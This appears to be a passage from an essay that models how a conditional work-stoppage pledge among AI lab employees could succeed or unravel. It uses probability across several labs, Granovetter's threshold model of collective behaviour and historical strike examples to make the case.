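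Signers who already worked only on safety would make no difference to the labs' progress by keeping the pledge. If they were a third of all signers, a 40 per cent completion rate would require 1,125 signers instead of 750 to take 300 people off work on advancing models. People who never signed might join in and make up part of the shortfall, as non-signers did when students burned their draft cards in 1967.

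Organisers shouldn't set the threshold at the number of people they need on strike. If they need 300 and the pledge takes effect at 300 signatures, a completion rate of 40 per cent would give them only 120 strikers. At the same rate, a threshold of 750 would give them 300, but the list would take longer to fill, and the longer wait would probably lower the completion rate.

### Five labs at once

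The May pledge would also have to hold at several labs at once. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping enough people out until the end. If those chances are independent, the chance that the pledge holds at all five is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). With the seven labs in the proposal, it would be about 21 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance that it holds at all five, each lab would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

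In practice the labs' chances would be linked, because employees at all of them would read the same news and face similar pressures. Suppose governments and executives have a 75 per cent chance of responding calmly, in which case each lab has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If they respond with hostility, each lab has a 35 per cent chance. Each lab's overall chance is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all five hold rises from 33 per cent, the figure for independent labs, to 58 per cent, because failures would tend to happen together. If the labs always held or failed together, it would be 80 per cent. If they tended to fail in different circumstances, for example because a government moved against one company at a time, it could fall below 33 per cent.

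Employees would also watch what happened at the other labs. If the labs' outcomes were independent, the strike would hold at exactly four of the five about 41 per cent of the time, which might still slow progress a good deal. But if everyone went back to work as soon as one lab gave in, the strike would fail at those four too. It would still have a 33 per cent chance of holding at all five labs, but otherwise nobody would be left on strike. The May proposal binds nobody unless every lab has enough signers, and this rule could encourage people to react like this by implying that a stoppage is worthwhile only if every lab takes part.

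### How a stoppage could unravel

So far the completion rate has been a fixed number, as if each signer decided alone. But if dismissal is less likely in a large group, each signer's decision depends on how many others she expects to stop. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can matter. In his imagined crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots.

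Granovetter called the number each person waits for a threshold. It is different from the number of signatures that triggers a pledge, so the table below calls it a starting number. It shows two groups of 100 signers:

| Starting number | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| None (they stop regardless) | 40 | 39 |
| 40 people already out | 35 | 36 |
| 70 people already out | 25 | 25 |
| **People who end up stopping** | **100** | **39** |

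In the first group, 40 people stop at once, which is enough for the next 35 to join them. That makes 75, which is enough for the last 25. The second group is the same except that one of those 40 people is more cautious. Only 39 people stop at first, and the next 36 are waiting for a fortieth, so nobody else stops.

A survey before the trigger would hardly distinguish these groups, since it would show 40 per cent ready to stop whatever others did in one and 39 per cent in the other. People also have to see how many others have stopped. If two of the 40 in the first group stopped quietly by taking a holiday, their colleagues would count only 38 and stay at work.

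The second group could still do better if all 100 stopped work on the same morning. Each would then find enough colleagues out to satisfy her, and nobody would have a reason to go back. But they would have to trust one another before they saw anyone act. A pledge with a fixed start date might create that trust. The Slovak doctors' union did something similar in 2011 by collecting resignation notices first and handing them in together.

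A stoppage can lose some people without collapsing. Suppose all 100 are out, and each goes back if the number still out falls below the number she required before joining. If 30 of the 40 who stopped regardless returned because of their visas, the other 70 would stay out. If one more returned, the 25 most cautious would follow, leaving 44. If another five then returned, the group of 35 would go back too, leaving four on strike.

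These numbers illustrate how a chain of decisions works but don't forecast what lab employees would do. Nobody has asked employees for their starting numbers, and they may not know their own. The model also assumes that everyone sees the same total and gives every colleague equal weight, whereas a researcher might care more about her closest collaborator, or one famous scientist, than about thirty strangers. It leaves out free riders, who would be less inclined to stop once enough others had.

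The simple version of the model also leaves out the employer. A lab could offer the most hesitant signers a raise, dismiss a few of the first to stop, or promise a safety review to anyone who came back by a deadline. Any of these could change people's starting numbers during the stoppage, as the Slovak government tried to do by offering more pay and threatening prison. Dismissals might frighten the next group into staying at work, or anger them into walking out sooner.
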